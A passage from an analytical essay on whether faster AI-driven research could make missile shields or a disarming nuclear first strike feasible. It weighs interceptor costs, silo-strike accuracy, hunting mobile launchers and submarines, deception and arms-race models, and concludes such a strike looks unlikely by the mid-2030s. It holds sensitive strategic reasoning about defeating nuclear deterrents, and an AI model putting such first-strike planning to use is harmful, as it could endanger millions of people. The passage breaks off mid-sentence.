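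The American Physical Society study concludes that many hundreds or even thousands of interceptors would have to be in orbit to stop a single missile. Pimpale allows for 10,000, which is not unusually optimistic, so the disagreement is about the price of the interceptors rather than the number needed.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on costs, estimated that a national missile defence of the kind Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors made up $743 billion of that, or about 60 percent. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors at an average of $22 million each, enough to engage ten missiles at once. Drag from the thin air at their altitude would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States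 would need roughly 30,000 over the 20 years.

The table compares these estimates with two from Lair and colleagues, who assumed a 30-second delay and interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres per second.

| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit | Price of each, in orbit | Cost of first constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | 10 | 100,000 | $0.2 million | $20 billion |
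| CBO | 10 | 7,800 | $22 million | $172 billion |
| Lair and colleagues, Chinese silo field | 110 | 27,300 | $4.3 million | $118 billion |
| Lair and colleagues, fast-burning North Korean missiles | 4 | 5,600 | $4.3 million | $24 billion |

CBO's price is 110 times Pimpale's. Pimpale starts with old estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, about $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money, and assumes that interceptors would become about ten times cheaper. But the Brilliant Pebbles interceptor never entered production, and it was supposed to weigh about 45 kilograms, while Pimpale's satellite would weigh more than 20 times as much. Lair and colleagues use a similar figure of $1.3 million, excluding launch, but call it the extreme low end. NFIRE, a US satellite launched in 2007 to test some of the technology, cost over $110 million in today's money and carried no interceptor.

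CBO's price may be too high. SpaceX has put more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites into orbit, so a company can build satellites in large numbers at a reasonable cost. Interceptors also need a powerful rocket and a seeker that can find a missile in flight, but much of the work on these would be on electronics and software. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor by a factor of two or three, which is a reasonable expectation for hardware of this kind by the mid-2030s, each would cost $7 million to $11 million. Buying CBO's constellation and replacing its interceptors for 20 years would then cost about $240 billion to $360 billion. If interceptors cost a tenth of CBO's price, the total would fall to about $72 billion, but each would still cost 11 times what Pimpale expects.

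The cost-exchange ratio depends heavily on the price of an interceptor. Each new missile at Hami requires about 250 more interceptors in orbit, which would cost about $50 million at Pimpale's price, $1.1 billion at Lair and colleagues' and $5.5 billion at CBO's. If a missile and its silo cost China $50 million, the ratio of the defender's cost to China's would be 1 to 1, about 21 to 1 or about 110 to 1. The defender would also have to replace the satellites every five years, while a silo lasts for decades.

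### Launch and production

Launches used to make up a larger share of the cost. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) describes older estimates that CBO had used, which ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000. Launches made up about two-fifths of those totals. In its 2026 estimate, CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, and launches made up less than 5 percent. This change came from reusable rockets, which owe little to automated research. Even free launches would now save little if the interceptors cost $22 million each.

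But $500 per kilogram is a forecast. At the 2026 commercial price of a Falcon 9, about $4,200 per kilogram, launching one of Lair and colleagues' interceptors would cost $3 million, more than twice as much as building it. Launch capacity could also be a limit. Pimpale's constellation would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which would take about 5,700 Falcon 9 launches, or 1,000 launches of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes. A fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year. AI could help engineers design better rockets and prepare them for flight more quickly, but a country would still have to build the rockets and launch pads and fly the missions.

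Production would be even harder. Pimpale expects an effective defence to take three to five years to build. Factories would have to finish almost 70 interceptors a day to make 100,000 in four years, and then about 55 a day to replace those that fell out of orbit. Automated research could simplify the design, plan the production line and help inspectors find defects. But running a factory takes a lot of practical knowledge that people have never written down, and Pimpale calls mass production the largest technical uncertainty in the plan. If engineers noticed a fault only after launch, thousands of satellites might already have it.

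### Golden Dome so far

In January 2025 Trump ordered the American programme, first called Iron Dome for America and soon renamed Golden Dome. The order called for a defence against missile attacks by any opponent, including Russia and China. The programme's present aims are more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders.

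Guetlein said the Pentagon plans to connect its existing sensors and interceptors so that they work together by 2028, and to add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons and better sensors, by 2035. He put the cost at $185 billion over ten years and argued that outside analysts did not understand the design. CBO says the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. His total and CBO's cover different periods and probably different systems, so the gap between them does not show that either is wrong.

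Space-based interceptors are at an early stage. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests of components. Flight tests should begin in 2027. For the next milestone, a contractor must show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Hitting a missile while its engines are burning would be much harder. Each contractor that passes this next milestone will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will receive another $40 million.

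The Pentagon has not committed to buying a full constellation. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein told lawmakers the Pentagon would not produce space-based boost-phase interceptors unless they were affordable. Without them, CBO's estimate for the whole system falls from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion. Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors in July 2025, but in September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve another $18 billion requested for Golden Dome.

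If automated research helps Golden Dome soon, it will probably be through software. Connecting existing radars and interceptors is largely a software job, and Lair and colleagues quote Guetlein calling command and control the programme's "secret sauce". Better software could help the United States use its present interceptors more efficiently, for instance by not firing at warheads already destroyed, but it could not increase the number of GMD interceptors from 44 to 1,000.

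CBO's much larger system would not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack either. TWZ quotes CBO's warning that either country could overwhelm the system with its existing missiles. Pimpale has in mind a shield that would face only the missiles that survived a first strike, which would be easier to stop than a full attack.

### Weapons that go around the shield

A nuclear-armed hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a ballistic missile, then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, so its path is too unpredictable for midcourse interceptors. Space-based interceptors could still attack the missile during its boost phase. Pimpale also expects few gliders in a retaliatory attack because they are heavy. Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three gliders.

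Cruise missiles fly low and under power, and most are slow enough for ordinary air defences in the right place to shoot down. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would attack coastal cities. Pimpale thinks a defender could stop it with sonar and torpedoes. The American Physical Society study describes another threat, short-range missiles launched from ships near the coast, which would give the defender very little warning.

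A defender would need different sensors and weapons for each of these threats. Automated research could improve the software that picks out a low-flying missile on radar or the sound of a drone in a noisy harbour. It could also make the interceptors cheaper. But the United States would have to protect every large city, and those on the coast would need defences against attack from both the air and the sea, because a rival could choose to attack wherever defences were missing.

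## Whether faster research could make a disarming first strike possible

A missile shield would face fewer missiles if its owner struck first. In a disarming first strike, a country would try to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. The attacker would have to destroy missiles in silos, find mobile launchers and submarines, prevent a quick launch in reply, and intercept any missiles the rival still managed to launch. It would have very little time, because the first explosions would reveal the attack.

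Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker would therefore already know where nearly everything was, apart from a handful of submarines. If the rival became alarmed, its launchers and submarines would leave their bases and become much harder to find, so the attacker would have to hide months of preparation from a rival with its own spy satellites.

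### Silos and accuracy

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press described how the United States might destroy Russia's whole arsenal. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. According to Pimpale, they counted 799 targets and calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads, because it takes more than one to destroy a silo reliably. That is about twice the 1,420 warheads the United States had deployed in 2022. Lieber and Press also assumed that Russia was on low alert and that its leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. Russia's forces were in much worse shape then than they are now.

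More accurate missiles would reduce the number of warheads needed for a disarming strike. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was undermining both of the main ways to protect nuclear weapons, because accurate missiles can destroy hardened shelters and better sensors can find concealed weapons.

Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power. A missile that lands ten times closer can destroy the same silo with a warhead a thousand times weaker. Lieber and Press noted that many countries already had shorter-range missiles that land within 50 metres of the target half the time. At that accuracy, a 5-kiloton warhead, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would be enough to destroy a silo. According to Pimpale, 0.3 kilotons would be enough at 10 to 15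 metres.

Attacking missile silos with smaller warheads would kill far fewer people. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that an attack on American silos might kill 1 to 7 million people with today's warheads, mostly through fallout, but 10,000 to 40,000 with warheads below a kiloton. Pimpale thinks a death toll in the tens of thousands would make a first strike easier for leaders to contemplate. But destroying bomber bases and deeply buried command posts would still take powerful warheads, so Fetter and Sankaran expect a full attack to kill several million people even if smaller warheads were used on the silos.

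Pimpale expects automated research to improve accuracy quickly because much of the work is on guidance software. Fetter and Sankaran think the largest gains would come from quantum sensors, which could measure a missile's motion far more precisely than current instruments. These sensors may become practical for navigation in 10 to 20 years, but engineers would have to make them small and tough enough for a missile, and the warheads would have to steer during re-entry.

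Even very accurate missiles would leave some risk. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the 110 silos at Hami, it would have only a one in three chance of destroying them all. Adding concrete would do little to protect the silos, but the rival could plan to launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrived.

### Warning and command

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, satellites and radars can detect the attack, and leaders can order a launch of their own missiles. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an American president would have to give the order at least nine minutes before impact to be sure of launching all the country's silo-based missiles in time, so an attack from close range could leave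 almost no time for a decision.

The missiles and submarines for a disarming first strike already exist, and Pimpale considers them the requirement that depends least on AI. Automated research could add most to cyberattacks on warning and communication systems, because that work is nearly all software. But an attacker could not safely rehearse on a rival's real systems, because a rival that noticed could fix the weakness and put its forces on alert.

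Russia's experience in Ukraine suggests caution. Just before its 2022 invasion, Russia disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces used, but Ukraine still organised its defence. More than 100 cyberattacks on satellite systems followed during the war, and Fetter and Sankaran found none as sophisticated as the first. They suggest that such attacks may work only once, when nobody expects them.

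An attacker might also try to kill the rival's leaders. Pimpale guesses that this would delay retaliation by about ten minutes while authority passed to someone else. It would also remove the people who could surrender.

The rival's quickest response is to adopt a policy of launching on warning of an attack, which it can do almost immediately if it already has warning satellites and radars. Both Russia and China have moved towards this policy. A Chinese army document describes launching a retaliatory strike after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads land. The United States keeps the same option, although a White House defence official said in 1997 that its policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating.

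Launching on warning makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed but a false alarm more dangerous. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night reporting hundreds of incoming missiles. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm.

A safer response is to replace a few large warning and communication satellites with hundreds of small ones, which an attacker could not easily destroy. This takes longer, since a new batch needs about five years at the present American pace.

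To disarm its opponent, an attacker would need a way to deal with hidden weapons, even if it had missiles with a short flight time or used a cyberattack, because a submarine that survived the attack could retaliate hours or days later.

### Mobile launchers

Once mobile launchers leave their garrisons, an attacker has to find them. Satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, which they get for only about 30 percent of the hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours. Pimpale points out that an attacker can wait for a clear day, but such days become rarer the more places the attacker has to watch.

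Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 88 of them could watch a given area 75 percent of the time, but each would have cost about $1 billion. ICEYE, a Finnish company, now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. Each can survey an area only about a hundredth as fast as the larger design, so matching the survey speed of one larger satellite would take about 100 small ones, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That is a saving of at most about half, though a large group of small satellites can also watch many places at once.

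Automated research could make the satellites cheaper and the image analysis faster, but Pimpale does not think a country would need AI to build the basic system. The United States already plans to launch satellites that track moving vehicles, starting in 2028.

The attacker would then have to tell launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a program that mistook one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That assumes a million other vehicles for each launcher. With 10,000 other vehicles per launcher, there would be one false target for each real one, and the attacker would need twice as many warheads as if there were no false targets.

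A recognition program may also fail without its users knowing. Defense One reported in 2021 that the US Air Force had trained one to find missiles in images taken at an angle, then tested it on images taken from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but an attacker would still have few images of how a rival's launchers would look in a war.

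An attacker that finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to cover the places a launcher might reach along a single road, and at least several dozen if it could use several roads or leave them. Destroying 100 launchers at 36 warheads each would take 3,600 warheads. The attacker could instead send new target information to missiles in flight, but the rival might interfere with the signal. For that reason, the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates.

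The rival has several cheap countermeasures. MacDonald's *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025), which Pimpale draws on, discusses hiding launchers when satellites pass, driving them through deep valleys, covering roads with metal mesh, jamming the radar, and using decoys. Pimpale thinks a country could do all of these within a few months.

The attacker could respond with satellites that detect exhaust gases escaping through the mesh. The rival would then need sealed tunnels or electric launchers, which would be slow and expensive to build. Pimpale argues that the rival would end up with something like the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned.

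But the rival might find a cheaper way to hide its missiles than tunnels. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an ICBM launcher that looked exactly like a common lorry from the outside. Fetter and Sankaran think nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even with the best satellite images. Russia or China could try the same idea, although they would need a missile light enough for an ordinary lorry to carry.

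### Submarines

Missile submarines have been vulnerable before. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and the US Navy laid listening equipment there. When longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay near home, American submarines followed them there. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green, uses this history to argue that intelligence services can find hidden nuclear forces more often than theories of deterrence assume.

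The US Navy has probably lost that ability since submarines became quieter. In 2018 a retired senior naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find China's missile submarines in a crisis, although analysts consider them noisier than Russia's.

An American attacker would know roughly where to look for Chinese and Russian missile submarines, because both countries keep them in coastal waters that their navies can defend. A Chinese attacker looking for American submarines would have to search much of the open ocean. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean, more than half the surface of the earth. If a sensor could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, watching that area continuously would take millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drone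 aircraft, about as many as the commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, about as many as the ships at sea.

A daily scan would not be enough for an attack either. A submarine moving at only 5 knots could be more than 200 kilometres away by the next scan, somewhere in an area larger than England. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an attacker would need many warheads to cover large areas of ocean, and that China has only about 600.

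Better sensors would help, but physics limits each kind:

- **Magnetic sensors** detect a submarine's steel hull. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Present sensors work at a few hundred metres, and quantum sensors might reach 10 kilometres.
- **Satellite radar** might detect the surface waves made by a shallow, fast submarine. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that one moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would make no detectable waves.
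- **Lasers** can reach submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, and China is working on a system that could reach 500. They cannot see through cloud or sea ice.
- **Neutrino detectors** could in theory detect a submarine's reactor through any amount of water. One existing detector contains about 50,000 tonnes of water. Pimpale is fairly optimistic about much smaller ones but admits that nobody knows whether the most powerful designs are physically possible.

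Pimpale argues that AI could combine weak signals from all of these, though none is likely to make the ocean transparent on its own. Pimpale also argues that most of the necessary work is in software. A country with a large enough lead in AI might build a useful system in two to four years.

Other specialists are more sceptical. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found real improvement only in using AI to process sound from passive sonar, which listens without making noise. Even that improvement was incremental. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that these technologies can protect submarines as well as threaten them. According to Pimpale, Stefanick expects the side protecting the submarines to benefit more over the next 20 years.

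Lieber and Press take the opposite view, that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the side hunting submarines. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that they had given no technically valid basis for this judgement about American submarines. Pimpale agrees that Lieber and Press did not examine these technologies in depth.

Pimpale also grants that the sceptics may be right if both sides keep up with each other, but expects AI to put one side years ahead. The danger then depends on how quickly the other side can respond. Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take five to seven years even with advanced AI. Suppose an attacker needs three years to build its sensors. If the rival notices after one year and then takes six years to build better submarines, the rival's existing submarines would be exposed for four years.

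However, a navy can reply in other ways. It can send more submarines to sea, have them move slowly and stay deep, or lead them past friendly sensors to reveal any drones that are following. Fetter and Sankaran suggest releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy mentioned playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. If these measures worked and took a year to prepare, the navy would have them ready before the attacker's sensors were complete. Faster research might therefore expose submarines for several years or not at all, depending on how well the decoys worked.

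### Hiding with the help of AI

The side hiding its weapons can use AI too. In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examined four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They recommended that the American military look for ways to use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, resilience to cyberattack, and "mission command", which lets junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

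The advice about deception matters most for a first strike. Edward Geist, one of the RAND authors, and Marjory Blumenthal had earlier proposed "fog of war machines" in the online magazine War on the Rocks. These AI systems would plan deception automatically. Such a system could coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and the movements of real units so that a rival's sensors collected plenty of data that nobody could interpret. It could also add false features to genuine signals, so the rival would have no reliable examples from which to learn to tell real signals from false ones.

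Image-recognition systems have a related weakness. Researchers can make tiny changes to an image that cause a system to misidentify it. The same changes often fool other systems, including ones whose workings the researchers don't know. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such attacks. They also found that every attack has a defence that stops it, so neither side has a permanent advantage.

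Deception is harder in practice than these examples suggest. A fake launcher has to fool cameras, radar and heat sensors at once, and the side building it may not know what sensors its rival has. A searcher with much better AI may also see through tricks that would fool an equal. RAND describes its assessment as preliminary, and it covers warfare in general rather than nuclear forces. Still, the hider only has to leave the attacker unsure about a few weapons, because a disarming strike requires being right about nearly all of them.

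### How attack and defence strengthen each other

Only missile defence can make up for failures in the other parts of the plan. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and the attacker fires interceptors that each have a 55 percent chance of hitting. The table shows the chance that at least one warhead gets through, using the interception formula from the discussion of missile defence.

| Warheads destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Risk with four interceptors per warhead | Risk with ten interceptors per warhead |
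|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Over 99.9 percent | 7 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 95 percent | 10 | 34 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 | 8 percent | Under 0.1 percent |

Without a first strike, even 2,000 interceptors would leave a 7 percent risk that at least one warhead gets through. After a strike that destroyed 95 percent of the warheads, 100 interceptors would reduce that risk to 0.3 percent. For each warhead destroyed on the ground, the attacker needs ten fewer interceptors, a saving of $700 million at the 2011 price. Better missile defence also allows the first strike to miss more warheads. An attacker that misses ten warheads but has ten interceptors for each is much safer than one that misses two but has only four for each.

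China or Russia may fear a missile shield that could never stop its whole arsenal, because the shield might stop the few warheads that survived a first strike. The United States already has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of ten surviving warheads.

The table assumes that the number of survivors is known and that the interceptors do not share a weakness. In reality, warheads survive in groups. Suppose the 200 warheads are on ten submarines, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine. On average ten warheads would survive, but the attacker would face either none or at least 20. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine escapes. With only 44 interceptors, the attacker could then fire about two at each of 20 warheads, and at least one warhead would almost certainly get through. The overall risk of that happening would be about 40 percent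 instead of 34, and the attacker could lose several cities rather than one.

Combining attack and defence also makes a surprise attack harder to keep secret. A country might disguise some of its sensors as commercial satellites, but Pimpale accepts that it could not disguise a large field of interceptors or a boost-phase constellation. Building them would warn the rival years in advance.

Pimpale therefore considers a second approach, in which a country builds everything openly and uses its superiority to make its rival give in without a war. The rival would have time to respond, and the leading country would have to keep improving its weapons faster than the rival could counter them.

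### Why leaders might refuse the odds

An attacker could test its missiles, sensors and interceptors separately, but it could never test the whole plan. It would have to rely on models to predict how the rival's crews, commanders and secret decoys would behave. Fetter and Sankaran give an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers needed eleven software changes to make the system work, and there would be no time to make such changes during a nuclear attack.

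A small chance that an assessment is fundamentally wrong can matter more than the risks it calculates. Suppose advisers tell a president that a strike would destroy 99 percent of the 200 warheads and leave an 8 percent chance that one gets through. If there is also a one in ten chance that they have overlooked something and 50 warheads would survive, the present 44 interceptors could not stop them all. The overall risk would then be about 17 percent, more than twice the advisers' estimate.

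Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A president might still doubt a more capable system. If people could not follow how it reached its answer, the president would have to trust it with the country's survival. The Air Force program overestimated its own accuracy, which shows why a leader might hesitate.

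*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" view, held by some strategists, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because an attacker would fear a small chance of retaliation. On this view, a state can deter attack without a secure second-strike capability, as long as potential attackers cannot be sure it lacks one.

But not every leader would weigh the risks the same way. In a comment below the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argued that an authoritarian government might accept more damage than a democracy for long-term security. A government that already expected a nuclear war might also attack on poor odds, because it would compare them with its odds if it waited. Doubt that a first strike would work therefore protects a rival better in peacetime than in a severe crisis.

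### Where the verdicts differ

Pimpale concludes that a disarming strike could become feasible by the mid-2030s if the United States or China gained a large enough lead in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States is unlikely to overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. Even if China fell behind, American doubts about a first strike would give China time to improve its forces, which would increase those doubts and give it more time.

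The essay expresses less confidence about countries that cannot build advanced AI. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, but according to the essay, its economy and armed forces are likely to become obsolete unless another country supplies it with AI. The essay suggests that Russia's political collapse may be more likely than a successful first strike. It describes smaller nuclear powers as easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of force. This is more convincing for North Korea than for Britain, whose few warheads are all on submarines.

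Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold. Winter-Levy added that contests between nuclear powers depend more on resolve than on military strength. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still has to limit its pressure on Russia over issues that matter greatly to Moscow. Fetter and Sankaran also think one advanced country is unlikely to gain a lasting advantage over another.

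*The Standstill Conundrum*, a 2021 essay, predicts that launchers and submarines will lose their concealment in 20 to 25 years, and that this will happen to all the major nuclear powers at about the same time. No country could then rely on a second strike, and all of them might have to keep their forces ready to launch at short notice. The essay suggests that this equal vulnerability could be stabilising, although one country might be ahead during the transition.

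These writers disagree mainly about how far ahead one country could get, and less about physics. Pimpale accepts that finding submarines is extremely hard and that today's missile defences are inadequate. The forecast depends on a lead of years, but Pimpale estimated the American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China could finish its mesh covers, decoys and new patrol routines before the United States had exploited its advantage. If one country's AI research accelerated sharply and the other's did not, those measures might come too late.

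The attacker would also have to turn its lead in research into a lead in equipment. Pimpale's forecast of two to five years leaves little time for that, since a new batch of satellites now takes about five years and a new missile about nine. AI would mainly shorten the desk work. The attacker would need sensors, interceptors and perhaps new missiles all at once, in large numbers and without serious faults, while a single reply from the rival could be enough to leave the attacker in doubt if it worked well enough.

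For these reasons, a disarming strike against Russia or China by the mid-2030s looks unlikely, though a sudden and lasting gap in AI would make one much more likely. A strike against a small country with few missiles and no submarines at sea is easier to imagine. Fetter and Sankaran think boost-phase defence might work against a country as small as North Korea, because interceptors could get close enough to its launch sites. Even against such a country, an attacker would need to find every mobile launcher, and if it missed one, it or an ally could lose a city.

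## Countermeasures, arms racing and arms control

A missile shield gives its owner an advantage only if it enters service before a rival has detected and countered it. Suppose the shield takes three to five years to build. A rival could prepare decoys in months but would need years to build more missiles, so the shield's value depends on whether decoys alone would be enough to counter it.

### How quickly a rival can answer a shield

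Under the rule used earlier for fielding times, the rival is exposed for the time it takes to notice the shield and prepare a reply, minus the time the shield takes to build. The table assumes the rival notices the shield one year after construction starts. The nine-year preparation time for a new missile comes from American schedules, and the others are rough assumptions.

| Reply | Time to prepare | If the shield takes three years | If the shield takes five years |
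|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, covers for launchers, new patrol routines | 6 months | Ready 18 months early | Ready 3.5 years early |
| More warheads on existing missiles | 2 years | Ready just in time | Ready 2 years early |
| More missiles and silos of an existing design | 4 years | Exposed for 2 years | Ready just in time |
| A new type of missile | 9 years | Exposed for 7 years | Exposed for 5 years |

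A rival would probably start several responses at once and rely on the quick ones until the others were ready. But each response works only against certain threats. Decoys and extra warheads on the same missile do not help against boost-phase interceptors, and covers for mobile launchers do not protect a missile in flight.

A rival could counter interceptors in orbit just by changing its firing plan to launch all the missiles in one silo field together, which is the worst case for the defender. Faster-burning missiles would help the rival even more, but could take nine years to develop.

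Pimpale argues that a rival with weaker AI could pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it. But on the earlier figures for China's silo field at Hami, even Pimpale's price of $200,000 per interceptor would only make the two sides' costs equal. Pimpale also expects the country with better AI to answer countermeasures faster than its rival can invent them. That is plausible when the answer is new software, which engineers can send to satellites in orbit. Changes that need better hardware, such as a new rocket engine, would have to wait for replacement satellites.

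The rival may also start responding before construction of the shield begins. More than 18 months after Trump ordered Golden Dome, contractors were still testing parts of its space-based interceptors on the ground. A rival that began two years before construction could have more missiles of an existing design ready a year before the shield was finished, even if the shield took only three years to build. It would get much less notice of better software for sensors or interceptors already in service, because nobody outside the programme could see the change.

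Early countermeasures protect deterrence but create other dangers. Pimpale expects governments that merely believe AI may weaken their deterrent to expand their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. One reader commented on the article that this could happen well before the mid-2030s, because it does not require a working missile shield.

### How long a lead in AI lasts

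Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find something better. Bracken therefore expects countries to spend much more on research, partly to watch what their competitors are doing.

AI has followed this pattern so far. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), found only a 2.7 percent difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models, though a difference in scores does not translate directly into months.

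Some observers thought the gap had closed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one web coding test. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. A general ranking can therefore make a follower look closer than it is for military purposes.

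An expert quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile". Pimpale is also unsure which country will lead in the 2030s, and thinks slower AI progress would favour China because it has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centres.

A seven-month lead could become more important if AI research sped up. Suppose the leader's research becomes five times faster once its models reach a certain level, and the rival's does the same when it reaches that level seven months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old rate. The gap in ability has grown fivefold, but the rival can still do everything the leader could do seven months earlier. Its engineers get each new tool seven months late, which matters little for a weapon that takes five or nine years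 to field. The lead becomes dangerous if the rival cannot speed up too, for instance because it has too few chips.

The United States is trying to create a shortage of computing power for Chinese AI companies. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a one-year interval, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six, which would add only about three months to China's lag if the models' quality did not suffer. A lasting shortage could also make each model worse.

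American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reported that this had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company. Z.AI responded with a smaller model, and says its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Distillation also requires access to the more capable model, so if American companies kept their best models for themselves and the government, Chinese developers could not distil them, and the American lead might grow without outsiders noticing.

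China is harder to hold back in AI because it has many AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a setback at Moonshot or Z.AI would not necessarily stop the others.

**Countries without leading AI companies.** Russia has little AI industry of its own and no advanced chip manufacturing. Pimpale assumes that Russia's armed forces would not trust a model run by a foreign company, and would therefore use open models, which anyone can download, that are several years behind the best. But Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber tests at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of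 2025.

Smaller nuclear states can download the same models. Britain and France, as American allies, may also get access to closed ones. All of them still need computers to run the models and factories to build what the models help design, and Russia is short of chips. They also depend on foreign companies to keep publishing their work. If China decided its best models were too useful to give away, Russia and North Korea could suddenly fall years behind.

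### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a pioneer of weather forecasting, drove an ambulance in the First World War and later tried to describe arms races mathematically. Richardson's model has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances and ambitions that would make each country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

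The race stabilises if *ab* is greater than *kl*, because restraint then outweighs reaction. If *kl* is greater, each side's additions provoke larger additions by the other, and the race grows without limit. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2 per year, *k* and *l* are both 0.1, and *g* and *h* are both 10, then *ab* is 0.04 and *kl* is 0.01. The race is therefore stable, and each country ends up with 100 units of arms.

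AI could speed up this race in different ways:

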